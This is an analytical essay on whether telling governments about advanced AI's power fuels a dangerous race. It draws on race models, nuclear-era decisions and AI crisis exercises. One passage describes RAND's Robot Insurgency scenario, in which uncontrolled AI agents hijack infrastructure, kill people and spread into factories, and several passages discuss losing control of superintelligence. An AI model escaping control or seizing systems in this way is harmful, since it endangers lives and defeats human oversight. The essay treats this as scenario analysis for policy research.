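Some theorists have found that information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in their ability to build AI and choose how many precautions to take. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. Disaster is certain if the winner took no precautions and impossible if it took full precautions. The model also includes enmity, which measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

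Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race between teams building AI. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, meaning each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and full precautions would set a team back by half the range of possible capabilities. Their formulas then give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak. Armstrong and colleagues described this as an information hazard, although they found that when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

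Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, questioned the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so they added a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little and states prefer to be careful. In that case, knowing each other's capabilities can make states safer, because states that discover a large gap between them compete less.

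They found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, which in their main illustration means a decisiveness above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, if two states are evenly matched and one gives up a tenth of full precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 65%. Nobody knows whether AI development is this decisive.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, apparently hoping that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. American officials did believe they were behind, but they sped up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The three researchers chose this case to illustrate their model, so it does not test the model. In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary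 for general readers, they also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Neither model supports keeping quiet about AI's importance, because both assume that every competitor already knows the prize is large. They vary only what competitors know about one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues' result might therefore be a reason not to tell a president that a Chinese laboratory is three months behind, but it does not apply to telling the president that AI could transform the balance of power.

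Beliefs about AI's importance also affect the risk in these models, because a leader who expects defeat to mean subjugation will act like a team with high enmity. In the two-team example, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public, and from 33% to 19% when they are private. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also think that states expecting rapid progress are likely to believe the race is decisive, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. An adviser who says that a lead of a few weeks will settle the future may therefore encourage recklessness, regardless of what leaders know about their rivals.

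Most of these models also leave out other competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With five teams, the risks in the first example rise to 60% with no information and about 67% in the other two cases. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would remove only part of the competitive pressure.

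### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government that fully understood AI's power would have good reason not to race. It takes two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper does not defend these assumptions, but argues that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be disastrous.

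Their argument has three steps:

1. A rival that shares these assumptions might attack to stop the project. If it could steal the research, it might keep up instead, but the leader would then lose its advantage.
2. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual advance. A rapid jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic.
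3. Whoever controlled the system would have overwhelming power at home too. The United States might win the race and lose the democracy it meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the RAND game when c is high. Each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Read in the usual way, their table gives these last two payoffs in reverse, but that would contradict their explanation.)

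With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In the RAND example with a cost of 30, the required chance was 80%. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. Restraint would still be stable in that case, but it would require much more trust, and their argument that verification could be "far from perfect" relies on a strong preference.

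Another of the paper's examples shows how a rational state might still build superintelligence despite the danger. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. On these estimates, the United States should build the system. An adviser could change the decision by showing that the risk of losing control is above 20%, or that China is less likely to go ahead.

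The assumption that states are well informed is doubtful. A leader may grasp the military advantage of advanced AI but not the danger of losing control of it, like the friend in Karnofsky's story who heard only half the warning. That leader would not see the race as self-defeating. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore gives advisers a reason to explain AI's dangers as thoroughly as its power.

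A government can also race without expecting a decisive advantage. In the RAND game, a modest prize is enough if the perceived downside is even smaller. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the prevailing aim in American politics was a general technological lead over China, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. A government could cut corners to keep that lead without sharing the hopes or fears about superintelligence in their argument.

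Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and therefore easier to inspect. But frontier companies develop general-purpose models for ordinary customers, so the same data centre may serve both those customers and a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

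Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also reject the view that racing is always a country's best choice, and argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The simplest version of the RAND game leaves out this effect because both countries choose at the same time. In practice, a public American crash programme would give Chinese leaders reason not to expect restraint.

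### Talk of a race

The way people publicly describe AI can also affect what governments expect of each other. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were concerned that describing AI development as a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely.

The RAND game suggests how this could happen. Talk of a race often implies that losing would be ruinous and that the rival is already accelerating. The first idea raises A − B. The second makes acceleration the best response even when both governments think the shared danger is severe. A leader could believe that the rival is accelerating without having any view on how powerful AI will become.

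Ó hÉigeartaigh has since researched where this language comes from. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper he wrote with the article's author and two others. According to the article, the technology industry's biggest players promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance".

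Investors in AI companies may gain if fear of China leads to lighter regulation, so policymakers have reason to check investors' claims about China, although a financial interest does not make those claims false. The article does not independently support the research, because its author worked on both.

One reply is that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the language of a race reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One" but describes states and firms using many policies to keep their advantage and shut out competitors. Abraham and colleagues point to American export controls and investment restrictions, and to similar industrial policies in China and the European Union. Leaders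 would have to respond to these policies even if nobody called the rivalry a race.

But two countries can be rivals without racing in the sense that premise 2 requires. They can compete for chips, markets and talent while both remain cautious about the most dangerous research. To show that they are racing, an adviser would need evidence that at least one is giving up safety for fear of coming second. Export controls and large budgets do not show this, and a leader who wrongly infers from them that the rival has abandoned caution could start the race.

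## What leaders did when told of earlier world-changing weapons

Premise 3 is that telling leaders how transformative AI may be changes what they believe and do. Records of earlier warnings can help show whether this happens in practice, which models cannot do. Since 1939, scientists, soldiers and intelligence officers have repeatedly told leaders that a new weapon would change the balance of power. Most of the well-documented cases involve nuclear weapons.

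### The atomic bomb

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August and reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". This first warning described both the power of the weapon and a rival who might get it first. It said that a single bomb carried by ship might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines.

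Roosevelt was preoccupied with events in Europe and took over two months to see Alexander Sachs, the economist who carried Einstein's letter, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein Letter*. When they met, he saw the point at once, telling Sachs, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," according to the Nuclear Museum. He approved uranium research because he believed Hitler must not be the only one with atomic bombs, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010).

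For nearly two years this belief led to very little. Roosevelt (1939) wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* that he had convened a board to investigate. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the board's first report asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The government's first grant was $6,000.

In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, received a draft report from a British group codenamed the MAUD Committee. The report proved decisive, and the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls it the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. The committee had concluded that about 25 pounds of the right kind of uranium would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that Britain could have the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943.

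James Conant, Bush's colleague, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but he changed his mind in September 1941 when other scientists showed him plans for a definite weapon. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October, summarising the British findings, discussing cost and duration, and emphasising how uncertain the situation was. Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible, but not to start production without further permission.

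This supports premise 3, and it suggests that careful wording doesn't make a warning safe. Bush's briefing was much better calibrated than Einstein's letter, but it did more to speed up the race because it gave Roosevelt reasons to think a bomb was practical.

The war partly explains Roosevelt's response. He already saw Germany as an enemy, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months after the briefing. Another Nuclear Museum account says that large-scale work on the bomb was then inevitable. In peacetime, the same report might have led only to more research.

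The scientists' fear of a German bomb had started the project, but Germany never came close to building one. American investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the project continued. Einstein later said that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail.

### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 President Harry Truman heard arguments both for building a hydrogen bomb quickly and for restraint. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August. Some American scientists, led by Edward Teller, wanted to respond with the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which would be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman apparently first heard of the idea in early October.

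The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. The committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Its members unanimously recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949), and three of the five commissioners agreed, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* reports. The members who opposed it included Conant, who in 1941 had insisted on being first.

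Two other members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. Their proposal offered Truman a way to hold back without having to trust Stalin, because they thought that the United States could probably detect another country's test and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if a country broke the pledge.

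His other advisers argued that the Soviet Union would not hold back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build the weapon first and feared that the Soviet Union might exploit any sign of weakness, according to the encyclopedia article *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who wanted the weapon, wrote to Truman that it might be "critically useful" against a large enemy force (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Atomic Archive).

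At the final meeting, on 31 January 1950, Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers said it could, and he decided to go ahead. The New York Review of Books notes that he announced only that the Commission would "continue its work", but in March secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman's question shows that he cared most about whether the Soviets could build the weapon. He could accept everything Oppenheimer's committee said about its horror and still conclude that he needed it, because it would be even worse if only the Soviets had it. Like the friend in Karnofsky's story, he acted on the part of the message that favoured racing. But his decision is weak evidence that experts should keep quiet. If the scientists who opposed the weapon had said nothing, Truman would still have heard about it from Teller's allies and the Joint Chiefs.

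The advice may also have made little difference. Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military establishment, but according to History Today he had little doubt about what he would decide. The Soviet test, the communist victory in China and pressure from Congress all pushed him in the same direction.

Herbert York was not a natural critic of the programme, since he had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, but he later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. However, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, Truman was right about the Soviets, though he could still have waited, because the United States had many more atomic bombs.

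### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

Advocates of secrecy sometimes cite a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, on 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the memo, which discussed a book al-Zawahiri had been reading. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through repeated warnings that almost anyone could make them from common materials.

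Warning the public about a weapon can draw an adversary's attention to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In November 1997 William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of biological weapons only because "the enemy" kept expressing concern about how easily they could be made. He may have been referring to Cohen. Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme began in May 1999.

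Zawahiri's explanation must be incomplete. Al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden declared it a religious duty to acquire them. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The warnings may have steered the group towards biological weapons without creating its wish to kill large numbers of people.

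American officials also misled al-Qaeda by making biological weapons sound easier to produce than they were. Al-Qaeda's programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax or the vaccines. The programme lost its laboratory when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

The memo matters for advice about AI mainly because Cohen was speaking on television. An adviser who briefs a minister in private does not inform a terrorist group, though the minister may later repeat the warning in public.

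### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and its leaders knew this would not last. Many officials discussed starting a war before the Soviet Union caught up. Gentile writes that the idea became widespread but that leaders were often cryptic about it, because Americans did not think of their country as striking first. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said openly that he favoured a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

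The hydrogen bomb made preventive war more tempting, since a future Soviet attack would be far worse. In a private memo of September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote that the United States might one day have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment. But he rejected a 1954 suggestion, from a study group working for the Joint Chiefs, that the country consider deliberately provoking war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat.

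In December 1954 the planning staff of the National Security Council (1954) predicted in a draft of basic US security policy that the Soviet Union would be able to strike a "crippling blow" at the United States within about five years. The planners saw no way to prevent this except by agreement or large-scale military action, but they still wrote that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". A later National Security Council report repeated that such a war was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies.

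The end of the American nuclear monopoly is the most important case against premise 1. American leaders had a clear and largely accurate forecast that power would shift greatly towards a government they considered hostile. Burdette and Demelash think states are more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one, yet the United States did not attack to keep its own, even in the years before the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons, when the temptation was presumably strongest.

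But the forecast did lead officials to consider an attack, as we would expect if premise 1 is true. Their reasons for holding back may also have been specific to that period. In the late 1940s the United States had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. By 1954, the planners expected total war to threaten the survival of both sides. They also worried that the Soviet Union might attack first if it thought the Americans were determined to go to war. A less risky way to stop the Soviet programme, such as covert sabotage, might have appealed to them more.

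When intelligence reports showed that China was close to testing a nuclear bomb, President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force, Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

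In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, examined the case for an attack and advised against it because he thought a Chinese bomb would change the military balance in Asia too little to justify the risks. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers said they would rather let China hold its test than mount an unprovoked attack. The president agreed, though they left open a joint strike with the Soviet Union, or an attack if war broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb in October.

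Robert Johnson's study is the clearest example of a more detailed account of a new weapon weakening the argument for force. The president had other reasons for caution, including a November election and the risk of a wider war, but advice on what the weapon could not do gave him grounds to wait. An adviser who follows Fearon's reasoning about the limits of AGI would be doing something similar.

### Israel's strikes and the war with Iran

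In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, believed that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them. He said afterwards that "another Holocaust would have happened". Begin's fears went beyond what his advisers told him, and the heads of both the foreign and the military intelligence services opposed the raid. Critics noted that an election was three weeks away. Many scholars think that Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme.

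In 2007, two leaders saw the same evidence and made different choices. Israel learned that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined. He wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann cites, that the Air Force could destroy the target easily but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would bring "severe blowback". His intelligence agencies also had little confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Israel bombed it that September.

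Both leaders believed that Syria had a secret reactor, but they differed over how dangerous it was to their own countries and over the consequences of attacking it. A small country within range of Syrian missiles had much more to fear. How the leaders acted on the same belief therefore depended heavily on who they were, and this may also be true of leaders briefed on AI.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, striking nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear facilities, including the enrichment plant deep under a mountain at Fordow. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon in a very short time. The US director of national intelligence had testified in March that her agencies did not think Iran was building one, but President Donald Trump said she was wrong.

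Trump acted on a more alarming estimate despite a measured official one, so premise 3 gives too much weight to what advisers say if it assumes that leaders simply accept it. Opportunity also mattered, because Israel had weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, in 2024, which made an attack less risky than a few years earlier. Fuhrmann thought, in a chapter written more than a decade before, that Iran's many sites lowered the chances of success, but this did not rule out an attack once other conditions had changed.

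### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen cases since 1941 in which a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. He also listed cases in which leaders considered an attack and decided against it. The table shows some of each.

| Date | Attack made or considered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | The Allies against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway | Several attacks during the Second World War |
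| 1967 | Egypt against Israel's Dimona facility | No attack |
| 1969 | The Soviet Union against China, which already had the bomb | No attack |
| 1970s | The Soviet Union against South Africa | No attack; Washington declined to help |
| 1980 | Iran against Osiraq | Minor damage, during the Iran–Iraq War |
| 1982 and 1984 | India against Pakistan's Kahuta plant | No attack; Indira Gandhi approved a strike, then called it off |
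| 1984 onwards | Iraq against Iran's Bushehr plant | Repeated attacks during the Iran–Iraq War |
| 1991 | The United States against Iraq | Heavy damage to some sites, during the Gulf War |
| 1994 | The United States against North Korea | No attack; the two sides reached a temporary agreement |

Most of the attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. At the time Fuhrmann wrote, states had bombed nuclear facilities only a handful of times outside such wars.

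For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled a dataset of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear infrastructure. They found that states are more likely to do so when the other country's acquisition of nuclear weapons seems highly threatening. The threat is greater when the two countries have a history of violent conflict, the country seeking the bomb has a highly autocratic government, or their foreign policies diverge.

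Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

Past conflict also mattered in these cases. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but Israel did not attack it, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. Nobody would have expected the United States to bomb British facilities in the early 1950s to keep Britain from getting the bomb. Leaders therefore do not use force only because they expect another country to become much stronger. They must also expect that country to use its strength against them, which is the fourth variable in Burdette and Demelash's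 framework.

In a working version of their statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's own cases. He says that Washington spared China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and that India held back from Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. Costs may deter leaders from carrying out an attack more than from considering one. The study looked at targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how far fear of nuclear retaliation would restrain a state considering an attack on an American or Chinese AI project.

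The dataset supports premise 1 more than premise 3 because it records which countries had nuclear programmes and how hostile their neighbours were, but not what anyone told those countries' leaders.

### Appeals to a shared danger

Some people warned leaders about new weapons hoping to prevent an arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the scientists building the atomic bomb, urged the American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He thought secrecy would cause an arms race after the war, and that telling the Soviets early might lead to international control.

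Bohr met Winston Churchill in May, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic when Bohr met him in August. But in September he and Churchill agreed in writing to reject the idea of telling the world about the bomb so that it could be brought under international control. They also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Roosevelt and Churchill had been following the project for years. They understood the weapon's power and wanted to keep the advantage, as we would expect if premise 2 is true. Bohr's proposal might have failed even if they had accepted it, because Stalin already knew about the project from his spies and might have seen no reason to stop his own bomb project. But the case shows that leaders who think they are ahead can be unmoved by a persuasive account of a shared danger.

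Warnings in the 1980s had a better reception. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations showing that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and bring freezing temperatures to much of the Northern Hemisphere, an effect known as "nuclear winter". A country that launched a successful first strike might destroy itself even if its enemy never fired back, which gave each side a selfish reason to avoid nuclear war.

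On 10 October 1983, President Ronald Reagan saw an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans watched the film when it aired in November. That month, Reagan's officials briefed him on the plans for nuclear war, and he described the briefing as a sobering experience. Four years later, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty eliminating their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

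Historians have good reasons to doubt that the film led to the treaty. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, and in March of that year he had already proposed a missile defence that he hoped would make them obsolete. In his diary entry about the film, he resolved to keep a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, but he had held both views before. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and the strain on the Soviet economy probably did more to make agreement possible.

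Warnings about nuclear winter had an equally mixed effect. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about it had been a great stimulus to act. But in 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the research strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which it already supported. Other scientists soon calculated that the cooling would be milder than the first studies had suggested, which made the warnings easier to dismiss.

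These cases show that some leaders took the danger seriously without racing harder, but they are weaker evidence that the warnings caused the leaders' restraint. The film and the research also reached leaders after both countries had built tens of thousands of warheads, when a further lead was worth little. Leaders who still expect a decisive advantage may respond as Churchill and Roosevelt did to Bohr.

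### The limits of the nuclear record

The cases are too few to establish a general rule, and many share causes. The hydrogen bomb, the debate on preventive war and the planning against China all arose from the Cold War, so they are not independent tests. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin (2019) notes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which frustrates policymakers who want direct lessons from the past.

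Historians also tend to study warnings because of what happened next. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is famous because the United States built the bomb, and few people would have heard of it if Roosevelt had ignored it. Similarly, an air strike is hard to hide, whereas a leader's decision to do nothing after a frightening briefing may be recorded only in a classified file. A list of famous cases therefore probably exaggerates how often telling leaders about a weapon leads them to act.

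Nuclear weapons were also easier to explain than AGI. After August 1945, advisers could show leaders photographs of Hiroshima. Even in 1941, the MAUD Committee could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need and how large the explosion would be. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate of AGI's military effect, and existing AI systems do not show whether a more capable one would let its owner dominate other states. Leaders may therefore find a warning about AGI less convincing than the one Bush gave Roosevelt. If they do believe it, they will have less evidence for judging how large the advantage would be or how long it would last.

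## What players do in crisis exercises about advanced AI

Crisis exercises are closer to experiments than historical cases are, because researchers can present the same invented crisis to several groups of advisers and record what each recommends. For premise 3, the exercises so far provide more evidence about how beliefs affect decisions than about how advice affects beliefs.

### Two Moonshots

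RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now counts hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the senior National Security Council officials who advise the US president, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss how to respond. The expert then tells them how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again before recommending a course of action.

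The scenario closest to the argument for silence is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times and describes in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company claims that its system has reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

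The players' advice depended heavily on what they believed about AI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

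This is roughly how governments reason in RAND's model of the race. It also complicates Karnofsky's story about the friend who hears only that AI is powerful, because all the players heard the same alarming news and some concluded that the United States should seek an understanding with its rival.

The exercise supports premise 2 more than premise 1. Players often proposed helping American companies through capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give them access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would speed up development, but they are not attacks. They may not even count as racing in premise 2's sense, since a country can build power stations faster without testing its AI systems less carefully. However, some players were willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China, and how seriously they considered them depended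 on what they thought a first-mover advantage would mean.

Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. Someone who imagines AGI matching human workers may expect years of gradual change, while someone who imagines it rapidly becoming superhuman may think there are only weeks to act. An adviser who tells a minister that "AGI is a year away" without defining the term could therefore cause more alarm than intended.

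The players questioned whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. An adviser who stayed silent would be withholding the kind of analysis they wanted. But RAND designed the series to find out what players need to know, what capabilities they lack and what plans they want ready, so the exercises encourage such requests.

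RAND's summary does not include the number of players who took each view. A strong link between beliefs and advice among most players would be much better evidence than a memorable argument between a few.

### When the danger is not a rival state

In Two Moonshots, the first alarming news is about China. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, by contrast, the players do not know at first who is responsible for the danger. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading and taking over factories.

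Smith and colleagues summarise four runs of this scenario, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the officials played in the same session, and analysts were most of the players in the other three.

Before the players learned who was responsible, they discussed how they would respond to different attackers:

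- If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad coalition and would want China to join it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

Players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Fear of AI therefore affected their recommendations in different ways. When they thought the danger came from AI itself, they saw China as a necessary partner.

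This gives some support to advisers who want to explain the danger of losing control of AI as well as its military value. But the players were responding to an attack that had already killed people, and a forecast that AI might escape control would be much easier to dismiss. Their case for force against China also differed from the one in premise 1, because they wanted to respond to an act of war and prevent a further move, not to stop China from becoming stronger through AI.

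Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. However, they identified several steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. An adviser who cannot reduce the uncertainty can still suggest such steps to leaders.

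RAND found a similar interest in defence in a scenario about biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The capability participants most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made existing threats worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

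The participants mainly asked for better surveillance, which shows that officials and experts can take an AI danger seriously and put defensive measures first. That preference does not rule out force, and they also debated when the United States should escalate.

### Playing the rivals

RAND's players all advise the same government. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game developed by researchers, teams instead represent the United States, China and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All of them are trying to build what the designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

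The companies usually raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies tended to side with their own governments, so the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing side often used military force to prevent the winner from deploying its AI. Players also sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan.

This is the most direct support for premise 1 in any of the exercises. It also differs from Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the state in the lead is more likely to attack.

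The game's design may explain some of this aggression. The designers set out to create conditions resembling a race, and they gave players roles with strong reasons to compete. A team about to lose has little to gain from waiting, and no player has to live with the aftermath of a war. The commitment problem could lead a real government to attack for similar reasons, but it would also have to consider the deaths of its citizens and the risk of nuclear retaliation.

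In these exercises, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so the race had no single winner. If real leaders expected this, they would have less reason to think a small lead would be decisive. But the timing depends on the rules of the game, so it does not show what would happen in reality.

Players cooperated in some games, usually after governments intervened. Even when they agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players heard about its dangers as well as its power. Learning about the dangers did not stop them from racing, although we cannot tell whether they would have raced harder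 otherwise.

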